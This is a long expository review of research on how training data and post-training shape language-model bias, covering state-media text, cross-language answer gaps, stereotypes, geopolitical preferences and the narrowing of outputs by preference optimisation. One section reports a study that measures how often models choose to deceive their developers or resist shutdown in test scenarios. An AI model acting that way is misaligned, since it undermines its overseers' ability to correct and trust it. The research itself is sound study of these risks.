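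In the first study, Waight and colleagues looked for state-coordinated text in CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus made from web crawls. They started with about 530,000 Chinese newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought". They then searched 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX for long passages with the same wording. They found matches in 3.1 million documents (1.64%), about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia.

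Matches were much more common in political text, ranging from 3.3% to 24% of documents that mentioned particular leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so blocking official websites wouldn't remove most of this text. Most matching pages contained official wording in only some sections. Research assistants checked pairs that only just met the threshold for a match and judged that at least 86% involved copying.

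The second study tested whether commercial models had seen such text, since their developers don't publish the training data. Waight and colleagues chose 1,000 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated text, gave the models the first ten words of each, and checked whether the models produced nearly the same ending. GPT and Claude models did so for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. In CulturaX, the opening words of the state phrases have more varied continuations than those of the common phrases, so the state phrases weren't easier to guess.

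### Does state-scripted text change a model's answers?

In the third study, Waight and colleagues experimented on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, whose training data contained very little Chinese. They continued pre-training separate versions of it, each on one of three sets of Chinese documents: news scripted by the government, other news from state-controlled media on similar topics, or ordinary web pages. They then fine-tuned each version on the same English instructions so that it could answer questions. GPT-4o judged whether each version's answers to 144 questions about China were more favourable to the government than those of a model without the extra Chinese text.

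After training on 6,400 scripted documents, the model gave more favourable answers in Chinese almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Training used at most 512 tokens of each document, or about 3.3 million tokens in total. The other two sets of text also made the answers more favourable, but less so. Part of the effect therefore comes from Chinese-language text in general, and scripted news adds to it.

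When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, for example, the original model said yes, as did the model trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages. The model trained on the same number of scripted articles denied it and described China as a democratic country.

The effect was largest in Chinese but spread to other languages. It was stronger in Japanese, which shares many characters and therefore many tokens with Chinese, than in languages such as Spanish and Russian. Waight and colleagues obtained similar results with Llama 3.1. The effect became smaller when they translated the instructions for fine-tuning into Chinese, so later stages of training can weaken a slant from the corpus.

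The experiment doesn't show how strong the effect is in commercial models. Waight and colleagues point out that the scripted text came last in pre-training, which probably increased its influence. The experiment also used a small amount of text on a single subject, whereas commercial models are trained on state media along with vast amounts of other text.

### Asking the same question in two languages

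If state media influence commercial models in the same way, those models should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. The fourth study tested this by asking GPT-3.5 questions about Chinese politics in both languages. Nine research assistants compared each pair of answers, translated into a single language, without knowing which answer came from which language. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable 75.3% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they did so 52.8% of the time, about what guessing would produce.

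With a language model as the judge and a wider set of questions, the share was between 69% and 88% for four GPT and Claude models. Some models were also more favourable towards Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States.

ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) gives an example from this research. When asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT said China is not generally considered one, but when asked in Chinese, it said the answer depends on how you define democracy.

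Questions written by researchers may not resemble what people ask, so the fifth study used 822 questions from real ChatGPT conversations and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites. All mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The answers were again more favourable in Chinese.

The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its language. With speakers so concentrated, a country's own media are more likely to supply much of the text about its politics in that language. Waight and colleagues asked four commercial models about 134 questions per country, in English and in the local language. In countries with low scores on the World Press Freedom Index, such as Turkmenistan and Vietnam, the local-language answers tended to be more favourable to the country and its government than the English ones. In countries with the freest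 media, such as Norway and Estonia, the local-language answers were about as favourable as the English ones, or less so.

The pattern also generally held when Waight and colleagues compared against Spanish or Chinese instead of English. It did not appear when they asked about the United States or China in the local languages, so these languages don't simply produce more favourable answers about every country.

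### How strong is the case against state media?

Waight and colleagues say that none of the six studies is decisive and that each study's results could have other explanations. The comparison of countries shows only a correlation, and countries with different levels of press freedom also differ in other ways. The press freedom index also covers journalists' safety, among other things, so it doesn't measure how much state-written text is in a corpus. People who write in Chinese may hold different views from people who write in English for reasons other than state control, and a developer's post-training may work differently in each language.

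Two of their limitations are harder to remove. Their collection of state-coordinated text covers only some of the ways China's government intervenes in the media and largely misses indirect effects such as self-censorship, so 1.64% is probably an underestimate. Also, nobody can compare a commercial model with an otherwise identical one trained without text from state-controlled media.

The case is still persuasive, because state media would explain all six results and most of the alternatives would explain only one or two. The experiment on Llama 2 matters most, since it shows that scripted news has a larger effect than other Chinese news on similar topics. The evidence is weaker on how much state media contributes to the difference between languages in commercial models.

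Most of the models in the main studies date from 2024 or earlier. Waight and colleagues report on their companion website that they repeated the tests of memorised phrases and the comparisons between Chinese and English and between countries on the newest models available at publication, and found the same patterns. They warn that developers could remove the difference between languages, for instance by having the system translate every question into English internally. State-written text could still influence the answers, but comparing languages would no longer reveal it.

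Governments can influence chatbots' answers without trying to, and according to ABC News, the researchers found no evidence that any had tried. State media are usually free to read, while many independent newspapers charge for access or are suing to keep their articles out of training data, so web crawls collect state text more easily. Waight and colleagues worry that governments now have a reason to exploit this.

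### Does text about AI affect how a model behaves?

The experiments on Llama 2, RoBERTa and GPT-2 all added text to a model that had already finished pre-training. Training from scratch is a better test, but it takes far more compute. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch to study a different kind of slant. Web text contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. The researchers asked whether training on this text makes a model more likely to choose such actions when told that it is an AI assistant.

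The researchers compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text. For another, they removed documents about AI, which made up about 9% of the pre-training data. The last two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the tokens. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

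The test gave each model a scenario and two possible actions. One action was "misaligned", meaning the AI would deceive its developers, resist being shut down or otherwise act against their intentions. Tice and colleagues based some questions on articles and others on textbooks, and wrote synthetic documents to match only the article questions. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

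| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added text about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI reduced misaligned choices on both sets of questions. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can remove precise facts but not general tendencies, and this result is some evidence against that. Adding text about well-behaved AI reduced misaligned choices much more, including on questions that the synthetic documents did not cover. But adding the same amount of text about badly behaved AI raised the rate of misaligned choices by only 6 points on the article questions and not at all on the textbook ones.

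A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action 50% of the time. The model trained on ordinary text was fairly close to that rate, so it had little preference either way. With added text about badly behaved AI, the rate was about 50%. The added text may have had little effect because the web already contains so much like it, but the study did not test this explanation.

All four models then went through the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action on 34% of the article questions, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. The model trained on extra text about badly behaved AI also chose it less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that exposure to bad behaviour early in training may make that behaviour easier to suppress in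 post-training. If so, the slant of a corpus can have the opposite effect on the finished assistant.

The margins of error reflect different wordings of the prompt, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the researchers trained the models again. The models were also tested on choosing between two written options, which is easier than behaving well in a long task. However, the same approach could test political slant, because it changes a small, known part of the corpus and leaves the rest alone.

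### Why a model's answers alone can't identify the cause

Outsiders usually see only a model's answers, and the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) shows how little these reveal about causes. In March 2026 the Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about online content, tested ten commercial models from six companies. Its questions covered leaders and institutions in five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The Board asked every question in English from an internet address in Australia.

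The models refused 14% of requests for protest flyers or satirical limericks about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. For both groups of places, they declined to give a political opinion 41% of the time and refused almost all requests to justify or satirise violence.

At least three causes could produce this gap. The corpus may contain less criticism of restrictive governments, or more warnings that such criticism is dangerous. Post-training may teach models to avoid anything that could put a user at risk. Or a company may have instructed its model to avoid certain leaders because of legal or commercial pressure. The Board says it can't tell which of these is responsible and that several may operate at once.

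Other results from the audit suggest that the models don't simply prefer restrictive governments. When the models did give opinions, they were less likely to say users should support these governments. They were also more likely to say there was no good reason to protest against them, but 57% of these responses mentioned "risk", compared with 12% for the permissive places. Concern for the user's safety could explain this pattern, and models could have learned that concern from the corpus or in post-training.

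Speech laws alone don't explain Taiwan's refusal rate, which was the fifth-highest of the ten even though Taiwan strongly protects free speech. Its dispute with China may make models treat it as a sensitive subject, but the audit can't show whether they learned this from web text or from later training.

The models' own explanations don't settle the question either. Claude Sonnet 4 refused most requests for a flyer about Turkey's president, and once wrote that it couldn't make such flyers about any political figure, "regardless of country". But it made flyers about Donald Trump and King Charles every time the Board asked.

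Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, made by a Chinese company, gave answers more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99% of their questions. More Chinese text in its corpus could explain this, but so could Chinese regulation of its developer. Comparing a base model with the assistant built from it would help separate these causes, but outsiders can't do this for seven of the ten models in the Board's audit because those models are closed.

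## Is a model's bias set in pre-training or in later tuning?

Researchers have compared many open base models with the assistants built from them, and the results conflict. Stereotypes about groups of people appear early in pre-training and barely change afterwards, but one model's strong preference for its developer's country appeared only after post-training.

An early comparison suggested that post-training strongly affects a model's bias. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys and compared the answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. Their similarity score is 1 when a model's distribution of answers is identical to a group's, and it falls the further the model's probabilities would have to move along the scale of answers to match. If everyone in a group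 answers "a great deal" and the model always gives the next answer on a four-point scale, the score is 0.67.

OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.773 for resemblance to conservatives and 0.774 for resemblance to liberals, while the post-trained text-davinci-003 scored 0.683 and 0.721. Santurkar and colleagues describe a shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy people. These scores show only a relative shift towards liberals, because the post-trained model resembled both groups less than davinci did, and its score fell further for conservatives. The post-trained model often put nearly all its probability on one answer, such as over 99% approval of Joe Biden, and no large group agrees that strongly. OpenAI disclosed little about how the two models were related, so comparing them doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of post-training.

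### Stereotypes appear early

Saved checkpoints allow a much finer comparison. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tested more than 780 of them for stereotypes. One of their main tests, CrowS-Pairs, has 1,677 pairs of sentences, such as "Old people can't learn new tricks" and the same sentence about young people. The score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, adjusted for length. A score of 50% means the model has no overall preference. The table shows the scores for OLMo 2 with 1 billion parameters.

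| Checkpoint | All pairs | Nationality | Race or colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 46.1% | 38.4% | 52.6% |
| 0.5% of pre-training | 54.9% | 46.3% | 55.5% |
| 7% of pre-training | 58.1% | 50.9% | 58.5% |
| End of pre-training | 59.7% | 53.2% | 59.5% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 59.1% | 56.5% | 56.7% |
| Final assistant | 59.7% | 57.9% | 56.3% |

Nearly nine-tenths of the overall rise in the stereotyping score came in the first 7% of pre-training. The final assistant had the same score as the model at the end of pre-training, partly because small changes in opposite directions cancelled out. Stereotyping by nationality rose by 4.6 points (a net 10 of 216 pairs), and stereotyping by race fell by 3.1 points (a net 16 of 508 pairs).

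An untrained model has no stereotypes, yet it scored 46% overall and only 21% on religion. The score probably depends on how the tokeniser splits words, so the change in score during training is more informative than the score's distance from 50%.

To find out whether the preferences follow the corpus, Yahia and colleagues counted words in samples of the training text. One test sentence describes Italy as full of "lazy" people, and its counterpart replaces "lazy" with "diligent". They measured how strongly "Italy" goes with each adjective by pointwise mutual information:

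$$\text{PMI}(u,v)=\log_2\frac{P(u,v)}{P(u)\,P(v)}$$

Here $P(u,v)$ is how often the two words occur within 40 words of each other. The formula gives 0 if they occur together as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they occur together twice as often. The more strongly the corpus linked the subject with the stereotyped word, the more strongly the model tended to prefer the stereotyped sentence, even after the researchers controlled for word frequency and sentence length. This correlation was absent in the untrained models, was consistently significant from 2,000 steps onwards, and lasted through post-training. It grew while the models were rapidly improving at predicting ordinary text. The models seem to acquire the stereotypes by learning which words occur together, although the evidence is correlational.

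### How much do the seed and the corpus matter?

Yahia and colleagues also compared ten Pythia models with 410 million parameters that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. Overall CrowS-Pairs scores ranged only from 48.8% to 52.8%, while scores for stereotypes about physical appearance ranged from 46% to 65%. But that category has only 72 pairs, and tossing a coin for each pair would produce the same standard deviation as the ten seeds did, 5.9 points. The wide range is therefore weak evidence that the seed changes how a model treats people's appearance.

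The choice of corpus had a larger effect. Across 25 models with 1 billion parameters, each trained on a different selection of text, overall scores ranged from 52.0% to 59.8%. The model with the lowest score was trained on the DCLM corpus after developers had filtered it strictly with FineWeb-Edu's classifier for educational value. The model trained on DCLM without that extra filter scored 59.2%. The 95% confidence intervals of the two scores don't overlap, so selecting educational text probably reduced stereotyping on this test. On StereoSet, a second test of stereotypes, the reduction was only 2 points and could be due to chance.

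Other changes to the corpus had no consistent effect. Removing Reddit brought gender scores closer to 50% on both tests but moved race scores in opposite directions. Keeping only the 10% of pages that another quality classifier ranked highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 for another.

### Does post-training change how a model produces stereotypes?

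A model's score could stay the same even if post-training changed the internal process behind it. Yahia and colleagues tested for this with activation patching, which copies internal numbers from one run of a model into another:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the stereotyped sentence and its counterpart normally. The researchers record its internal numbers for every token at every layer, and the difference $L$ between the log-probabilities of the two sentences.
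2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent the subject, such as "Italy". This should weaken any preference that depends on the subject.
3. In the patched run, they keep the noise but restore the clean numbers for one token at one layer, and measure how much of the preference returns.

The share that returns is:

$$\frac{L_{\text{restored}}-L_{\text{corrupted}}}{L_{\text{clean}}-L_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

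Before post-training, OLMo 2 had an average $L$ of 0.241 for sentences about gender. Adding noise reduced it to 0.145, and restoring the subject at the first layer reversed 70% of that drop.

The researchers then copied activations from the clean run of the model before post-training into the corrupted run of the post-trained model, and did the same in the other direction. If post-training had changed how the model encodes the subject, the copied activations should restore less of the preference than the model's own. At the first layer, they restored almost the same share, within 0.024, in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2.

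This was a fairly easy test to pass because post-training had hardly changed the parameters. The median cosine similarity between corresponding matrices was at least 0.987, where 1 means the same direction. The noise also removed only 40% of OLMo 2's gender preference. Some of the remaining 60% may be unrelated to the subject, for example if the stereotyped word is more common.

Yahia and colleagues found that ordinary post-training leaves stereotypes in place, and they conclude that effective debiasing requires intervention during pre-training. But ordinary post-training mostly has other aims, so their results don't show that post-training designed to remove stereotypes would fail.

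### Preferences between countries

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about geopolitical bias. They compared seven base models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters with the assistants built from them. Each of their 79 scenarios describes a dispute between two countries, such as one shooting down a military aircraft from the other that had entered its airspace. The model answers A or B to indicate which country acted more justifiably. They rotated eight countries through the scenarios and averaged the results over both orders of each pair, so that any tendency to pick one letter would cancel out.

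They measured preference in log-odds, the natural logarithm of one option's probability divided by the other's. A log-odds of 0 means no preference, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 for China, and −1 means the same odds against it. The base version of Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored −0.15, which gives China a 46% chance and is not significantly different from neutral. The post-trained version scored +2.91, or odds of 18 to 1 for China.

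Answers to some scenarios depended on wording, so Bladon and Bent also asked which country acted *less* justifiably and used the responses as a coherence filter. A model that favours China should choose China when asked who was more justified and the other country when asked who was less justified. The filter kept a scenario only if the answer reversed in this way in at least 70% of the combinations of 14 models and three languages. Of the 79 scenarios, 31 passed. Lowering the cutoff to 50% would keep 75 without changing the direction of the effects.

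Six of the seven base models scored between −0.73 and −0.15. Bladon and Bent call this near-neutral, though −0.73 means odds of about two to one against China. Post-training then moved all three Western-made models (Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma 4) further from China, by 0.72 to 2.04. The four Chinese-made models varied more.

| Model and developer | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 |
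| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu AI) | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 |

Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China, and Yi moved away from it. GLM's was the only base model far from neutral, but Bladon and Bent left it out of their claim about base models because its developer may have already trained it on example instructions. Mistral's base model gave A and B a combined probability of only 0.04%, so its score describes only a tiny part of its predictions.

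Post-training moved six of the seven models in the direction associated with the developer's country or region. If each direction were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur 12.5% of the time. A test that also uses the size of each shift gives a p-value of 0.032, but Qwen's shift is much larger than the others. Without GLM, the count is five out of six, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 22% of the time. The study therefore provides strong evidence about Qwen, but only weak evidence that post-training generally moves models in the direction associated with their developer's country or region.

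Even Qwen's preference depends on how the question is worded. An instruction to be neutral reduced one measure of it from +3.09 to +1.37. When Qwen had to explain its reasoning before answering, its log-odds fell to +0.84 and its actual choices were almost evenly split, because it tended to choose whichever country was option B.

### Which stage of post-training sets a model's stances?

Developers disclose too little for Bladon and Bent to say which part of post-training caused the shifts. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ran the post-training stages themselves on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models. At intervals during training, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

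Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers quickly, in a direction that depended on the examples. Training on WildChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, raised the share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points in a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters, and nearly all of this came in the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, barely changed the share of neutral answers but raised the share of supportive ones by 15 points. The relevant examples leaned the same way, with 72% of those in WildChat neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca supportive. Both sets were made mainly to teach models to follow instructions, so the opinions were a side effect.

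Preference optimisation on two popular datasets then had less influence. Bhatia and colleagues call this influence minimal, but its size depends on the topic and the algorithm. On abortion, the largest change they list for one of these datasets was 13 points. On climate change, the SimPO algorithm raised the share of supportive answers by 27 points, a larger change than Alpaca had produced on immigration.

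Bhatia and colleagues attribute the generally small changes to the data. The preferred and rejected answers usually take the same stance and differ in style or length, so they teach the model little about stance. To test this, they had the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, and marked the supporting answers as preferred. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model directly on the pairs, then raised support on immigration by 53 points. SimPO raised it by 15. PPO, which uses a separate reward model and penalises the model for moving away from its fine-tuned version, had no effect at its standard setting, but a weaker penalty allowed larger changes.

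The same explanation could account for a result that seems to contradict theirs. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, tested the checkpoints that the Allen Institute released for OLMo 3 and OLMo 3.1. The prompt describes a user who will toss a coin to decide whether to request a harmless or a harmful task, and stops just before the result. A neutral predictor would give heads and tails the same probability. The 32-billion-parameter base model roughly did so, and supervised fine-tuning made no difference. After preference optimisation, the model gave a higher probability to the result that led to the harmless task.

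A parallel version of the model, trained to reason at length, went through the same stages but never developed this preference. Its preference data compared the outputs of a stronger and a weaker reasoner, while the ordinary assistant's data compared chat responses. In both studies, the effect of preference optimisation seems to depend on how the preferred answers differ from the rejected ones.

### What the base model contributes

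Bhatia and colleagues deliberately left pre-training out of their study. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated the influence of pre-training from that of fine-tuning by fine-tuning two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each other's instruction data as well as their own. They repeated each combination with three random seeds. They tested for 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in a question pulls the answer towards it. They mostly measured bias by comparing the model's answer with its own answer to a neutral version of the question.

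Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and measured the distances between models. Models with the same base were 1.18 apart on average, compared with 1.33 for models with different bases. Models with the same tuning data were 1.24 apart, compared with 1.28 for models with different tuning data. The base model therefore made more difference than the tuning data, but neither grouping was tight. On the silhouette score, which measures how well groups separate and has a maximum of 1, grouping by base model scored 0.10 and grouping by tuning data scored 0.03.

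The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned. This matters because they did their own tuning with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters and so may limit how far tuning can move a model. However, the experiment can't isolate the effect of the corpus, because OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture.

One of their measurements is relevant to the near-neutral base models in Bladon and Bent's study. It concerns belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. The base versions of OLMo and T5 scored 0.04 and −0.03 on one measure of this bias, neither significantly different from zero. After their original fine-tuning, they scored −0.32 and +0.50. When the researchers swapped the tuning data, most of the OLMo models still had negative scores and most of the T5 models still had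 positive ones. A base model that scores close to zero can therefore still influence whether fine-tuning raises or lowers its score.

Pre-training can also affect preference optimisation through the reward model, which scores answers during training. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten reward models based on Llama or Gemma score every token in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Of two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data, the Llama-based one gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom", and the Gemma-based one to versions of "Love".

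Of the ten models, those based on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, and those based on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the word probabilities of the pre-trained Llama and Gemma models. The difference persisted when they trained their own reward models on identical data. When human raters' choices are used to train an assistant through a reward model, the assistant is therefore also exposed to biases from that reward model's pre-training.

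### Why do the results conflict?

Stereotypes and national loyalties may be different kinds of bias. The stereotypes in these tests are links between words that occur throughout the corpus, and post-training data probably does little to contradict them. Deciding which country acted justifiably is a judgement, and assistants learn from many examples of how to make them. Qwen 2.5 provides the best evidence for this explanation because it appears in both studies. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version, post-training changed the average preference for stereotyped sentences by between −4% and +10%, depending on the type of stereotype. In the 7-billion-parameter version, it shifted the model from near-neutral to favouring China by odds of 18 to 1.

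Judgements also come from pre-training. Ceron and colleagues found political leanings in base models, and Waight and colleagues made a model more favourable to China's government by further pre-training it on state-scripted news.

The difference in measurement probably explains part of the conflict. Yahia and colleagues compared the probabilities of whole sentences, which any base model can supply. Bladon and Bent's test required the model to connect the letters A and B with two countries, and a base model that doesn't make this connection will appear neutral whatever it has learned about China. Yahia and colleagues saw a similar problem on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias. The smaller OLMo 2 models tended to choose particular letters, which may be why their bias scores were near zero even though they preferred stereotypes on the sentence tests.

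Bladon and Bent acknowledge that base models may have biases their test doesn't detect, and that post-training may reveal an existing bias instead of creating one. Their results give this some support. All seven base models became more favourable to China when the scenarios were in Chinese, by 0.06 to 0.81 log-odds, so pre-training had given them at least some association between the language and the country. The shift may be partly due to the translations, which imitated the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency.

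Measurement can't explain every finding, though. Nguyen used the same plain-text prompt and next-token probabilities for the base model and every later checkpoint, and still found a preference that first appeared during preference optimisation. Sentence probabilities can also miss a change in behaviour, because an assistant may learn not to express a stereotype while still giving the stereotyped sentence a higher probability.

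A third possibility is that some developers deliberately introduce bias when they tune their models. Alibaba has legal and commercial reasons to avoid offending China's government. But Qwen favoured China about as much in politically charged scenarios (+3.10) as in others (+3.09), such as airspace incursions and trade disputes. It even favoured an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, Zhaodong, over one called Bretherland. If Alibaba tuned Qwen to favour China on sensitive subjects, the effect spread well beyond those subjects. The preference could equally be a side effect of examples chosen for other reasons, like the neutral answers that models learned from WildChat. The scenarios leave out Taiwan, Xinjiang and Tiananmen, where deliberate tuning would be easiest to detect.

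The evidence best fits the view that pre-training sets most word associations and post-training sets many of the stances an assistant expresses. It is much less certain how far a base model determines the outcome of its post-training.

### An experiment that could decide

Bladon and Bent suggest testing models with a public checkpoint for each stage of training. OLMo 3 would be suitable, and Nguyen has already shown that the method works on it. Such tests would show when a preference for a country first appears, but not whether the base model already had a hidden tendency towards it.

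To test for a hidden tendency, researchers could fine-tune Qwen's base model to answer multiple-choice questions, using only examples unrelated to countries or politics. If the model then favoured China, the preference would almost certainly have come from pre-training. If it interpreted the questions correctly but remained neutral, Alibaba's post-training would be the likely source.

A fuller experiment would control both pre-training and fine-tuning. Researchers would pre-train two models of the same design on corpora that differ only in how they portray one country, then fine-tune copies of each on two sets of answers with opposing stances. They would repeat every combination with several seeds and test every checkpoint with sentence probabilities, forced choices and free answers. Post-training would have set the final preferences if they depended only on the fine-tuning answers, and pre-training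 would have set them if they depended only on the corpus. If the same answers moved the two base models by different amounts, the effect of post-training would depend on pre-training. The experiment would be expensive but feasible, since Tice and colleagues have already pre-trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters to compare different portrayals of AI.

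## Why do tuned models give a narrower range of answers than their training text?

Post-training usually makes a model's answers less varied, whichever way it shifts them. Asked to pick a random weekday, Qwen3 chooses Wednesday about 80% of the time, according to the forum post *Training language models for controlled stochasticity*. Part of this narrowing follows from the mathematics of preference optimisation.

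### How a slight preference becomes a near-certain answer

Preference optimisation with a reward model looks for the model $\pi$ with the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. For a prompt $x$ and possible answers $y$, training tries to maximise:

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. In practice, developers usually measure the penalty from the model they have after supervised fine-tuning. Collecting the logarithms turns the expression into $\beta\ln Z(x)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, where:

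$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1 and doesn't depend on $\pi$. The divergence is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

The rewards come from raters' choices, usually through the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that raters prefer A to B with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$. If they prefer A 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the reward gap is $\ln 1.5\approx0.41$. If the base model gives A and B equal probability, the tuned model's odds of producing A rather than B are $1.5^{1/\beta}$ to 1.

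| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Odds of A to B | Share of answers that are A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 98% |
| 0.05 | 3,325 | 99.97% |

Only $\beta=1$ reproduces the raters' split, but developers often use much smaller values. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes 0.001 as common. At that value, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better answer about $10^{43}$ times as likely.

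The 98% figure assumes that the reward model matches the raters' choices exactly, that training reaches the optimum, and that nobody rescales the rewards. Halving all the rewards has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. The Bradley–Terry model can't distinguish a group in which everyone leans slightly towards A from one in which 60% always want A and 40% always want B. If the raters are like the second group, the tuned model almost never gives the answer that 40% of them want.

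The KL penalty limits the narrowing but doesn't cause it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that maximising reward with no penalty leads to a degenerate distribution. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with a penalty, every answer the base model could give keeps some probability, but an answer with a probability of $10^{-43}$ will never appear in practice.

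If two answers earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the base model, whatever the value of $\beta$, so a correct but unusual solution remains less likely than an equally correct common one. GX-Chen and colleagues propose giving the rarer answer extra reward. If $z$ is the good answer that the base model finds most likely, every other good answer $y$ gets the reward of $z$ plus $\beta\ln(\pi_{\text{base}}(z)/\pi_{\text{base}}(y))$. All the good answers are then equally likely under $\pi^*$. They report that this improved both quality and variety in language models.

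### Raters prefer familiar text

Raters may not treat equally good answers equally. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people favour text that is typical, and they model this by adding $\alpha\ln\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)$ to the true reward. The optimum becomes:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

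Suppose a base model gives answer X a probability of 70% and answer Y 30%, and the two are equally good. Raising both probabilities to the power of 2 and rescaling them to sum to 100% increases X to 84%, and a power of 5 increases it to 99%.

A test for this preference used 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had scored as equally correct. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, with an estimated $\alpha$ of 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which base model measured typicality. These estimates use the average log-probability per token, so they don't give the exponent for a whole answer. The pairs were matched only on correctness, and typical text may be more helpful for other reasons, such as being clearer.

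If the preference for typical answers is real, it would help to explain why different companies' models give similar answers. Similar answers will be typical of base models trained on similar web text, and tuning will then favour those answers in each model.

### Which training stage removes the variety?

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared stages of training on a model with 7 billion parameters that summarised Reddit posts. They sampled 16 summaries of each post. Reinforcement learning from human feedback produced better summaries than supervised fine-tuning, but those summaries varied much less in wording and meaning. Summaries of the same post contradicted one another about as often under both methods. When the researchers strengthened the penalty for departing from the starting model, variety fell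 further. The formula for the optimal model predicts that variety should rise, so real training evidently doesn't always match that optimum.

Supervised fine-tuning can remove even more variety. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks and measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

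| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Ordinary assistant | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

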